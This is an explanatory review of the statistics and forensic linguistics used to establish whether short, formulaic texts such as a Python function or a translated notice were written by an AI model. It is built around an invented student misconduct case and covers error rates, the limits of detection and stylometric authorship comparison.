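# Establishing AI Authorship of Short, Formulaic Texts: Code and Translations

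## What has to be proved, and how errors are counted

Establishing AI authorship means showing that an AI model, not a person, produced a text. The models at issue are large language models, which are trained on huge collections of writing and code to continue a text one word or symbol at a time. The work draws on forensic linguistics, which applies the study of language to legal disputes, and on machine learning, where researchers train classifiers to separate human writing from model output. Most of that research concerns essays, news stories and other long prose. Examiners have much less evidence to work with in short texts with a fixed form, such as one function in a program or one sentence on a web form.

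Dana, an invented student on a university course in software localisation (adapting programs for users of other languages), is working in a group of three on a website's registration form. Her name is on two pieces of it. One is a twelve-line Python function that checks whether a visitor's entry is a real date and returns it in a standard format. The other is an English translation of a two-sentence Spanish notice: "You may cancel your registration at any time. We will delete your data within thirty days." The course forbids AI models in assessed work. An instructor pastes both artifacts (the texts in dispute) into a detector, which marks them as machine-made, and the university opens a misconduct case in which Dana could lose her place.

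### Four questions about one text

The instructor's suspicion sounds like a single question, but it contains four, and each has its own name and methods.

- **Did Dana write it?** This is authorship verification, which Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, define as deciding whether one person wrote both a disputed text and a text of known authorship. The examiner needs samples of Dana's earlier work.
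- **Who in the group wrote it?** This is authorship attribution, the choice of an author from a list of candidates. The survey by Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, separates closed lists, which are certain to include the true author, from open ones, which may not.
- **Did a machine write it?** This is machine-origin detection, and it is all that the instructor's tool attempts.
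- **Which model wrote it?** This is model attribution.

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. If the function doesn't match Dana's earlier code, a partner may have written it, or Dana may have copied it from a programmer's years-old forum post. If it does match, a model may still have produced it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Tokens to Files* that a model filling a gap in a human file inherits the naming and layout of the code around it, so a function it added to Dana's file would look like Dana's work.

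Closed candidate lists cause a different problem. A list of three students always yields a student's name, even if a chatbot wrote the function. A list of models can lead to the opposite error, attributing a person's code to a model. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes a classifier that distinguishes code by two closely related OpenAI models with more than 97% accuracy. Its benchmark consists of AI-written programs, so the classifier would still attribute a function that Dana typed herself to a model.

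A classifier that does well at one task also won't necessarily do well at another. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on sorting code into twelve classes, one for humans and eleven for families of models. The best classifier recognised 99.6% of the human samples and 80.7% of OpenAI's, but only 23.6% of those from Alibaba's Qwen family and 7.0% of those from DeepSeek. It also labelled as human nearly half of the code from StarCoder, a family trained largely on open-source human code.

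Even proof that a model wrote the function would not establish that Dana used the model or broke a rule. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) separates four claims that people tend to run together: the text resembles model output, a model produced it, this person used the model, and this person broke a rule. Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. A partner could have pasted the function into the shared project under Dana's account, or Dana could have used a kind of help that the course allowed.

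### Who asks

Different people need to prove different links of that chain. Courts usually start by asking which person was responsible, since the dispute is about who sent a threat or wrote a will. AI involvement is now an issue in those cases too because, as Mikros notes, defence counsel can suggest that a model wrote or altered the document.

Universities ask whether a student broke a rule, and some don't count a detector's score as evidence. *Argus* (2026) describes a system for large programming courses that uses scores to decide which submissions staff should read first; a high score is "never treated as evidence of misconduct". The paper lists innocent causes of high scores. A student who has programmed before, or is repeating the course, may use features the lectures haven't covered yet. Another may draft code in a separate editor and paste it in, which looks like a sudden burst of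 work.

Software companies often want to know which lines of their own programs came from a model, even when they are not accusing anyone. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), who work at the bank Capital One, give risk management and productivity analysis as the reasons in *HybridCodeAuthorship*. The call for ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a research competition in detecting machine-written code, adds hiring tests and software security. Translation clients want to know whether the human translation they paid for is lightly corrected machine output. People who build training data for AI models want to keep machine translations out of it, which is the motive of Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. Before regulators write a rule about AI-made text, they need to know whether anyone could detect a breach.

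The harm an error does depends on why someone is asking. A data builder who mistakes some human sentences for AI output and throws them out loses little, but the same mistake about Dana's work could end her degree.

### Text that is both

Machine-origin detection usually assumes that every text is either human-written or machine-written, but Dana's function could be hybrid text, made by a person and a model together. She might have typed it and asked a model to repair one line, or asked a model for the whole function and then renamed every variable. Her translation would also be hybrid if she ran the Spanish notice through a translation program and then changed "erase" to "delete".

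Whether a test should call a text written partly by a model AI-authored depends on the definition someone chose when labelling the training data. Schnell lists several possible definitions: the final text contains any machine-produced words, most of its words are machine-produced, the model wrote the first draft, or the model supplied the organisation or main argument. Suppose a model wrote two of the twelve lines in Dana's function. Xu and colleagues label a file "AI-involved" if a model generated or substantially modified any part of it, so the function counts as a positive. Under a majority rule, it counts as human.

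Researchers have tried finer labels. Huang and colleagues report that some studies count all co-authored text as machine-written, while others give it a separate class. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four grades, from human-written through low and high AI involvement to fully AI-generated. Finer labels do not make the classes easy to tell apart. When Orel and colleagues gave their classifiers a separate class for hybrid code, meaning human code that a model had rewritten or completed, the best one recognised 39.1% of it and called 58.1% fully machine-written. Dana may therefore have written the first version of her function even if a classifier labels it "machine".

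The choice of label also changes the error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested commercial detectors on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely called these essays AI-written, but its false alarms grew about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI use.

Some methods skip the labels and estimate how much the person contributed from how well their prompt predicts the finished text. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) examined these methods and found that the same articles averaged 85% human or 15% human depending only on which prompt was on record. It concludes that text scores cannot establish the person's contribution without evidence of what the person added and how the text came about.

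The problem also arises in translation, where it can affect the test data. Yemanberhan and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that some of their "human" reference translations were corrected machine output. If so, the classifier was trained partly on hybrids labelled as human.

### Why code and translation are hard cases

Both of Dana's artifacts are formulaic text. Their purpose largely fixes their form, so different authors tend to write nearly the same thing. In the notice, she could have chosen "can" over "may", "erase" over "delete", or "30" over "thirty", but little else, because the Spanish sentences determine the content and order, and most paraphrases would change the legal meaning. The function leaves somewhat more room in variable names, comments and the handling of bad input, but Python's syntax dictates much of each line, and any sensible programmer would call the standard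 date library. Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, the amount of choice, in bits, that a writer has at a given point. Where entropy is low, a person and a model may well produce the same characters.

Xu and colleagues found byte-identical pairs in their own data, with the same low-entropy code appearing as both a human sample and a machine sample. No classifier can label both copies correctly. Schnell states the general rule that if a text could have come from either source, no one can identify its source with certainty by reading it.

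Short, tidy human work can also be mistaken for machine output. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) report that their classifier labelled a two-line human function, which sorts a list and returns its lower half, as machine-written. They blame the lack of comments and the one-line style. They also suspect that competitive programming problems, which make up much of the available data, have so few valid solutions that different models' answers converge, which would also make it harder to identify which model wrote a piece of code. Formulaic prose has a similar problem. Mikros cites work in which literature reviews, one of the more standardised parts of an academic paper, drew an unusual number of false alarms.

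### How to count errors

A detector can mistake human work for a machine's or a machine's for human work, and the common measures weigh these errors differently. Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 short functions of known origin, 900 written by people and 100 by models. It flags 45 of the human functions and 80 of the machine ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of human texts that the test wrongly calls machine-made | 45 / 900 = 5% |
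| Recall | Share of texts of one kind that the test identifies correctly | Machine: 80 / 100 = 80%. Human: 855 / 900 = 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the two recalls; 0.5 is chance | (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875 |
| Macro-F1 | Average over the classes of F1, a score that combines precision and recall | (0.71 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.84 |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other | For a flag: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 |
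| Base rate | Share of comparable texts that are machine-made before anyone examines this one | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |

Precision is the share of texts given a label for which that label is correct. Here 80 of the 125 flagged functions are machine-made, so precision is 0.64. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It is 0.71 for the machine class.

Measuring a false positive rate requires texts that are certainly human-written, and these are getting scarce. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that at one threshold the detector Pangram flagged 14.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. The paper calls these flag rates rather than false positive rates because some of the writers may have used AI. The old essays in the admissions study gave a sound false positive rate, but the researchers could not estimate how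 often the detectors missed AI use because they had no record of which later applicants had used it.

A likelihood ratio applies only to the two hypotheses it compares. In the verification cases that Barlow and colleagues treat, these are "the candidate wrote the disputed document" and "the candidate did not". The ratio of 16 in the table compares "a model wrote it" with "a person wrote it", so it cannot be used to identify the person. Courts already see likelihood ratios in other forensic fields. In an example from *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025), an expert reports that a comparison is 5,000 times more likely if two samples have a common source.

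The number a detector displays is usually not a likelihood ratio. Schnell observes that "98% AI" may be a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look AI-like. Turning a raw score into a likelihood ratio requires calibration against cases of known origin. Barlow and colleagues compare this to correcting a weather forecaster. If it rains on only 60% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts need adjusting before anyone can take them at face value.

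### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is the figure outsiders hear most often. It is 93.5% in the test above, but a program that always answered "human" would score 90%.

Accuracy can be misleading when one class dominates the data. Chauhan and Nur trained a classifier to identify the source of code from eleven options, on data that was 88.4% human. It reached 88.4% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.086, because it had learned to label almost everything human. The translation study has the reverse imbalance, with about seven machine versions for every human one, so a program that labeled everything machine would be right about 87.5% of the time. Yemanberhan and colleagues report balanced accuracy for that reason.

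Balanced figures still average two kinds of error that matter very differently to Dana. In their human-or-machine task, Chauhan and Nur reached a recall of 0.938 on machine code and 0.760 on human code. Despite a balanced accuracy of about 0.85, the system wrongly flagged 24% of the human samples, and a flag was only about four times as probable for machine code as for human code. A low false positive rate isn't enough by itself either. When Yemanberhan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to judge English medical translations without showing it examples, it wrongly flagged 10% of the human ones but caught just 16% of the machine ones. A flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which is close to no evidence.

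The size of the tested text matters as much as the choice of measure. Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories people created before 2022. The false positive rate was under 1% for whole files, 9.9% for eight-line blocks and 17.3% for single lines, because averaging over a whole file hides most of the local mistakes. Dana's function is twelve lines long, so the block rate is the better guide to her risk, and a vendor quoting the file rate would understate that risk about tenfold.

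Errors can also increase under distribution shift, when a test is used on texts that differ from those it was built on. The macro-F1 of Chauhan and Nur's system for distinguishing human from machine code fell from 0.993 to 0.845 when the test data included new programming languages and kinds of software. Xu and colleagues found that the false positive rate in the programming language with the worst results was about ten times their overall rate.

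The last quantity needed is the base rate, the share of all texts that are AI-made, which cannot be determined from the detector's properties. Schnell imagines a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-made, 95% of the flagged essays are AI-made. If one in a hundred is, that figure drops to about 16%.

The useful number for Dana is how often this detector flags students who wrote the same date check themselves. If the course is old enough, the instructor can measure this by running the detector on answers that students handed in before 2022.

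## How much evidence a short text can hold

Some texts hold too little evidence for any test. Even an instructor with many old answers for calibration may find that no detector works well on twelve lines of Python. Before running a test, an examiner can estimate how much evidence a text holds from its length and how differently people and models write each part of it.

### Adding up the evidence

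Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Dana's notice has about 18 of them. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) expresses the probability of a whole text in the standard way, as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. An examiner who knew all these probabilities for both human writers and models could calculate the text's probability under each, then divide the machine figure by the human one to get the likelihood ratio.

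Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token contributes its own amount of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the ratio. If models write "may" in the notice 80% of the time and people 40%, the word contributes one bit towards a machine origin. "Registration" contributes nothing if everyone translating the Spanish would use that word, and a token that people choose more often than models counts against a machine origin.

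The divergence per token is the average evidence each token contributes, measured over texts that models wrote. The expected evidence in a text is this average times the number of tokens. A likelihood ratio of about 1,000 needs 10 bits, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A text of 200 tokens reaches that at 0.05 bits per token, and a text of 2,000 tokens at 0.005. Dana's notice has 18 tokens, including the full stops, so it would need an average of about 0.56 bits per token.

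The evidence in individual texts varies widely around the average. If a text's total is the sum of many small contributions, the totals roughly follow a bell curve, and when the average is 10 bits, the standard deviation is about 5. Around two thirds of the machine-written texts would then have ratios between about 25 and 40,000, and about 3% would look more like human work than machine work.

Nobody knows the true divergence for date checks or cancellation notices, so these figures are for planning. They do show where to expect trouble. If both people and models are nearly certain to write the same next token, that token adds almost nothing, however many such tokens the text contains. (Watermarks, which hide a pattern in a model's free choices, run into the same shortage.)

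### The ceiling on any detector

The same quantities limit how well a detector can perform. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any one set of texts. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both. The texts that a detector flags are one such set. Its probability is the recall when a model is writing and the false positive rate when a person is, so:

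recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues derive this bound from a classic result in statistics and show that a detector using the exact likelihood ratio reaches it. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts are machine-made, even the best possible detector misclassifies at least ½(1 − TV) of all the texts.

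By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence of the whole text in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A 40-token text with 0.001 nats per token has a D of 0.04, so its TV is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. A test with a 1% false positive rate therefore catches at most about 15% of machine-written texts of this kind.

Even the 15% ceiling is too high, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when the false positive rate is low. The divergence between a detector's yes-or-no answers on human and machine texts can't exceed the divergence between the texts themselves, and this gives a tighter ceiling of about 5% for the same 40 tokens. At this divergence per token, catching 90% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate would take at least 3,800 tokens, far more than a function or a form sentence has.

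These ceilings describe performance over many texts. A single short text can still be an exception, for instance if a student leaves in a line such as "Here is the updated function with error handling".

### When most people write the same thing

Suppose that 60% of students and 90% of model runs produce the same standard date check, character for character. Finding that function in Dana's file then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 in favor of AI authorship, or about 0.6 bits of evidence. The ratio is the same whether the function has 12 lines or 120, because once the writer has settled on the standard version, the remaining tokens follow from that choice and add no separate evidence.

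If Dana wrote anything other than the standard version, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.40, so her function is four times as probable from a person as from a machine. A formulaic task can therefore give stronger evidence for clearing a student than for accusing one. A detector that flagged the standard version would catch 90% of the machine-written functions and wrongly flag 60% of the student-written ones. With equal numbers of human and machine functions, even a better detector would misclassify at least 30% of them, because people and machines often write the same standard version.

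### What detectors achieve on short prose

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured the effect of length directly. They cut encyclopedia articles, news stories and product reviews, and machine-written passages on the same topics, to between 10 and 200 tokens. They then ran three detectors that need no training, setting a separate threshold for each length and aiming at a 5% false positive rate. Binoculars, which compares how surprising a text is to two related models, did best:

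| Tokens | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9% | 10.5% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 21.6% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.1% | 29.3% | 7.1 |
| 200 | 6.8% | 59.1% | 8.7 |

The other two detectors caught about 37% of machine texts at 200 tokens and under 4% at 10. All three are open research tools and the machine texts came from two small open models, so a good commercial detector may do better. Doing worse on shorter texts isn't limited to these tools, though, as *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that every detector it tested got worse as essays shrank from about 300 words to 50.

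Janga and Zhan also give a formula for the text length needed by a detector that averages a score over tokens. The required length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human and machine scores, so halving the gap quadruples the length. If the gap is a quarter of the standard deviation of a single token's score, 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate takes about 160 independent tokens. Neighbouring tokens in real text depend on each other, and with the moderate dependence that Janga and Zhan simulated, the requirement rises to 298. For their simplest real detector, the formula gives a length of about 1,100 tokens for 80% recall, but this is an extrapolation because they tested nothing longer than 200.

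A threshold set on long texts can also fail on short ones. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts cross the threshold by chance. When Janga and Zhan set the Binoculars threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token passages, the false positive rate was 29.4% instead of 5%. By contrast, the simplest detector's scores for human writing drop on short passages, so the old threshold flagged only 1% of the human passages and the detector lost recall. An instructor who pastes an 18-token notice into a tool built for essays usually can't know whether its false positive rate has risen or its recall has fallen.

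Setting a threshold for each length controls the average false positive rate only for the mixture of texts used to set it. At 50 tokens, a single threshold set on pooled texts wrongly flagged 13.2% of the encyclopedia passages and 0.8% of the news. A threshold for date checks therefore has to be set using date checks.

### The dispute over whether detection is possible

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used the TV bound to argue that detection gets harder as models improve, a claim researchers have debated since. The paper measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. It proved that AUROC can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, so at a TV of 0.2 no detector can exceed 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89.

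The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on the assumption that better models write more like people and so shrink the TV. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways. In an artificial language with three-token sentences, where they could calculate the TV exactly, larger neural networks came closer to the original. They also collapsed the vocabulary into five groups and compared four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with the kind of web text it had learned from, and the larger models again came closer.

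This evidence is weak for present-day models, because the models in both experiments had only learned to imitate a body of text. Chatbots are also trained to produce answers that people rate highly, which can give them a recognisable style. But a user can ask a chatbot to write like a second-year student.

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the bound but argued that detection can still work, because a detector may get more than one sample. If the samples are independent and come from one source, the TV between human-written and AI-written collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples are added. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. At a TV of 0.1, an AUROC of 0.9 takes a couple of hundred samples, give or take a constant factor. In one of their experiments, giving a simple word-based classifier two passages from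 the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Schnell considers the two papers compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the two sources become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more evidence can help tell them apart as long as some difference remains.

The second result offers Dana's instructor very little. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases like a suspected bot account, where an investigator can collect hundreds of posts, but the instructor has only one date check. Asking a chatbot for a hundred more would show how the chatbot writes, but it would add no new observation of whoever wrote Dana's. The function's twelve lines aren't twelve independent samples either, because once the first line imports the date library, most of the rest follows. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that more samples are needed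 when the samples are dependent.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, later objected that both sides treat human writing as a single known distribution. A university has thousands of students who each write differently, and it usually doesn't know how any one of them writes. Some will write much like a model. Suppose 10% of students are within a TV of 0.05 of machine output. A detector with 80% recall must then wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest submissions on average, or 750 out of 10,000. If the university requires that no student have more than a 1% risk of being wrongly flagged, and the student closest to the model is at a TV of 0.05, recall can't exceed 6%.

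Garland chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The bound is weak if every student writes very differently from the model. But Garland expects people and models to write more alike on tightly constrained tasks, and a date check is among the most constrained tasks in coursework. Better detectors can't remove this problem, which can arise even if models don't improve.

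### Pooling several artifacts

Chakraborty and colleagues' reply becomes useful when an examiner has many artifacts known to share an author. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios add across independent texts, as they do across tokens. The standard function that 90% of model runs and 60% of students produce gives a ratio of 1.5. Seventeen independent tasks like it, all answered in the standard way, give a combined ratio of 1.5 to the power of 17, or just under 1,000.

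In practice it takes more functions, because a model departs from the standard version one time in ten and each departure counts heavily as evidence of a human author. A model-written function yields an average of 0.33 bits of evidence for AI authorship, so reaching 10 bits takes about 31 functions. A human-written function yields an average of about 0.45 bits of evidence for human authorship.

*Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of authorship in short code, tried to match C++ fragments from public projects to their authors among 106 human programmers. The fragments averaged 4.9 lines. Attribution was correct about 70% of the time with one fragment, 95% with two by the same person, and 99% with fifteen. Classifying each fragment separately and then averaging the results worked better than merging the fragments first. Single lines made up 57% of the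 misattributed fragments.

Those conditions made attribution easier. The true author was always on the list, and each programmer had supplied at least 150 fragments. Dauber and colleagues also knew which fragments belonged together, because the version control system recorded who last changed each line. In Dana's group project, such records identify only an account, so evidence from outside the detector has to link the artifacts. That evidence also has to show that they were all made the same way, because a pooled ratio compares "a model wrote all of these" with "a person wrote all of these". Neither describes the work of a student who used a chatbot for three tasks out of twenty.

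Pooling several texts by one person fails badly when a detector makes the same error on each. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT. At standard settings, the detectors' false positive rates on these manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', although the author and the content stayed the same. If a detector reacts to style, it will react the same way to everything a person writes.

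Suppose a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and all its false positives come from one student in twenty, whose work it always flags. If it flags ten pieces of Dana's work, treating the flags as independent gives ten likelihood ratios of 16, which multiply to about a trillion. The true ratio is at most 20, because one honest student in twenty would get the same ten flags. Running the detector on work that Dana certainly wrote herself would show whether she is one of those students.

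How an examiner combines results also matters. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, show that false positives accumulate across texts when an examiner treats a source as a machine after any single flag. With a 5% false positive rate and independent errors, an honest student who hands in 20 pieces has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once.

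Their alternative works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and compares each new text's score with the score of a random human text, betting that the two sources differ. It concludes that a machine wrote the texts only if the stake reaches 20. If the two sources have the same average score, the chance of that ever happening is provably below 5%. This guarantee doesn't hold if Dana's own style scores differently from the comparison texts. The test will then eventually classify her work as machine-written, and testing more of it makes that error more likely.

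### Deciding whether to test at all

An examiner should settle the following before running a detector, because a decision made after seeing the score tends to follow the score.

1. **How long is the text?** Count only what the writer supplied, leaving out template code and wording that the assignment fixed. At 50 tokens, a flag from the best detector in Janga and Zhan's study multiplies the odds by about four. There may be no relevant error rates at all for the shortest artifacts. Orel and colleagues left code of fewer than six lines out of their benchmark, and Yemanberhan and colleagues concluded that single translated sentences carry too little signal for reliable detection.

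2. **How many free choices does it contain?** List the places where a competent writer could have done something else. The notice has about three ("may", "delete" and "thirty"). If models always made Dana's choice and half of all people did, the three together would give a ratio of 8. Only a choice that people rarely make and models often make is worth much more. Old submissions and repeated model runs can supply the frequencies, within limits. If none of 100 earlier students made a choice, its true frequency could still be about 3%, so the examiner can't safely claim a ratio above about 33 for it.

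3. **How much related material is there?** Look for other artifacts that reliable records tie to the same person, preferably on different tasks so that the evidence is independent, and for earlier work that could show whether the detector misreads that person's style.

4. **What has the detector achieved on texts of this kind and length?** Janga and Zhan propose a rule for this. Choose a minimum acceptable recall, estimate the detector's recall on known machine texts of the same length, and if even the optimistic end of the estimate falls short, return "insufficient evidence at this length" for every such text. With a minimum of 80%, their rule declined to judge at every length they tested. At 50%, it allowed only Binoculars at 200 tokens. The rule looks at a text's length and never at its score, so it leaves the false positive rate of the remaining verdicts intact.

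The right answer is "cannot be determined" when the text is short, the choices are few, and nothing reliable links it to other work, or when nobody has measured the detector's errors on comparable texts. That answer should count neither for nor against the person, and the inquiry can continue. When an experiment is weak, Schnell advises running a better one. An instructor can do this by asking a student to explain the work or change it under supervision, basing each question on the previous answer. This tests whether the student understands the work, which may be what the course needed to know, although a student who understands a function perfectly could still have taken it from a chatbot.

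Dana's notice fails the first two checks, and no detector's result on it should count as evidence. Her function might just be worth testing if the instructor has a few hundred old answers to the same exercise and a reliable record of her other code.

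## Comparing a text with a named person's known work

An examiner who can't tell whether a machine wrote Dana's function can still ask whether Dana wrote it. Forensic linguists have long done this kind of verification on ransom notes, wills and confessions. People often infer too much from the result, concluding that a chatbot wrote the function because it doesn't look like Dana's work.

### Idiolect

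Forensic comparison depends on the idea of an idiolect, one person's habitual version of a language. Mikros names two assumptions behind it: each person's habits are distinctive, and they recur steadily enough from text to text for an examiner to compare them. The habits can be ordinary. Twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto of the Unabomber, an American mail bomber, to the earlier writings of Ted Kaczynski. Many educated writers use some of them, but the combination of all twelve pointed to Kaczynski.

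The linguist Andrea Nini's Theory of Linguistic Individuality (2023) explains where such habits come from. In this theory, people build sentences from stored chunks, ranging from word endings to whole phrases, rather than word by word from grammatical rules. Each use makes a chunk more automatic, so one academic gets used to writing "it is known that" and another "it is well established that", without either noticing. A person's grammar at a given moment is the set of chunks they can produce automatically, and their idiolect is the series of these grammars over a lifetime.

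If Nini is right, a person's old writing samples differ slightly from how they write now, which matters for a student who is still learning. It also follows that chunks nearly everyone has stored, such as "of the", can't identify a writer. Dana's notice consists mostly of such chunks, including "at any time" and "within thirty days".

Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, argue that grammar can identify a person, as gait or handwriting can. They find telling habits easy to spot in texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but the notice has only 18 tokens.

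### Choosing what to compare

The examiner first collects writings known to be by the named person. These should be close to the disputed text in date and register, meaning the style people adopt for a particular kind of occasion. For the notice, the ideal samples are official Spanish notices that Dana translated this year. Her messages to friends would be a poor substitute. Someone also has to be sure that she wrote the samples unaided. Supervised work is safer than homework from after 2022, which may contain model output. If it does, a match would show only that both texts were produced in the same way.

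The examiner next needs a reference population, a collection of comparable texts by other people who could have written the disputed one. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*. The top of the likelihood ratio measures similarity, or how well the disputed text fits the candidate's writing, and the bottom measures typicality, or how well it would fit anyone's. If Dana and every other translator always write "may" in cancellation notices, finding "may" in the disputed notice doesn't help show that Dana wrote it.

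The examiner then decides which features to count. Function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, are the traditional choice because writers pay little attention to them and need them whatever the topic. Short sequences of characters also work well, but they can reflect the topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of "f th", which occurs in "if the" and also in "elf theme". If all of Dana's known translations concern registration forms, a method that counts character sequences or recurring phrases may match them to the disputed notice because of the topic.

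### Scoring the similarity

The best-known score is Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. The examiner takes the most frequent words in a reference collection, perhaps the top 150. For each word, the examiner works out how many standard deviations its rate in the disputed text lies above or below the collection's average. This number is the word's z-score. The candidate's known writing gets z-scores in the same way, and Delta is the average gap between the two sets over the n words:

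Delta = (1/n) × Σ |z(disputed) − z(known)|

Suppose "the" accounts for 6% of words in the collection, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If its rate is 7% in the disputed text and 6.5% in a candidate's known writing, the z-scores are +2 and +1, and "the" contributes a gap of 1. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the closest match.

The same arithmetic shows why Delta needs long texts. Dana's notice has sixteen words and no "the", so its z-score for that word is −12. If she had written "the data" instead of "your data", the rate would be 6.25% and the z-score +0.5.

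Delta also finds a closest match even when the true author isn't among the candidates. The impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published in 2014, addresses this by testing one candidate against "impostors", people who certainly didn't write the text. A program compares the disputed text with the candidate's writing and the impostors' writing, using a random subset of the features. It repeats this many times with new random subsets, and the score reflects how consistently the candidate comes closest. The true author should come closest more consistently than someone who happens to share a few habits, because those habits won't be in every subset. Koppel and Winter got useful results from pairs of texts as short as 500 words.

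The method can fail when the impostors are a different kind of writing from the texts being compared. Nini and colleagues report a test by Oren Halvani on chat logs, in which the method was right 92% of the time when the impostors were other chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, barely better than chance, when they were business emails or academic articles. An instructor who compared Dana's notice with whatever English prose was at hand would risk similarly poor accuracy.

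Nini and colleagues' own method, LambdaG, first hides the subject matter by replacing most content words with their part of speech. The notice would become roughly "You may VERB your NOUN at any NOUN. We will VERB your NOUN within NUMBER NOUN." LambdaG then builds a simple statistical model of the candidate's grammar, which estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it. It also builds as many as a hundred such models from random sentences by other people. For each token in the disputed text, it divides the probability under the candidate's model by the probability under each of the other models, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The text's score is the sum of these averages.

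Hiding the content words improved accuracy on all twelve collections that Nini and colleagues tested, and an examiner can still point to the tokens that raised or lowered the score. In the notice, though, it removes two of the three places where Dana had a real choice ("delete" and "thirty"), leaving only "may".

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

LambdaG's raw score has the form of a log-likelihood ratio but overstates the strength of the evidence. Barlow and colleagues found many raw scores between 50 and 100, when a score of 4 should already mean that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the candidate wrote the text than if someone else did. They suspect that repetition is the cause. The method adds up token scores as if each token were independent, but a writer's fifth use of a habit adds much less evidence than the first.

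Calibration corrects the scale. The examiner runs the method on many pairs of texts of known authorship, some by the same person and some by two people. A standard statistical technique, logistic regression, then finds the shift α and the scale β that best turn scores into honest ratios:

calibrated log-likelihood ratio = α + β × score

The pairs have to resemble the case, but nobody has settled how closely. Barlow and colleagues point out that even how an examiner puts together the different-author pairs affects the result. Pairing strangers' writing with the disputed text can give a different ratio from pairing it with Dana's known writing.

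To check the outcome, researchers use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, on a further set of pairs:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

A system that always returned a ratio of 1 would provide no information and have a Cllr of 1. Values near 0 are best, and a value above 1 means the ratios are misleading on average. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily: a same-author pair with a ratio of 16 adds a penalty of only 0.09, but one with a ratio of 1/16 adds 4.1. There is no agreed figure for a good Cllr. On academic papers, LambdaG had a Cllr of 18 before calibration and 0.89 after it.

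Calibrating with too few pairs can make results worse. With only 40 calibration pairs for emails and 60 for tweets, Barlow and colleagues sometimes got a Cllr above 1 after logistic regression. A course of thirty students, each supplying one same-author pair and one different-author pair, would yield 60 pairs. Barlow and colleagues propose two corrections that need no calibration set. One divides the score by the square root of the number of tokens in the disputed text. The other multiplies it by the share of tokens that occur only once, which reduces the score most for repetitive texts. The second correction matched or beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests. They have no proof of why it works and advise examiners to validate it for every case.

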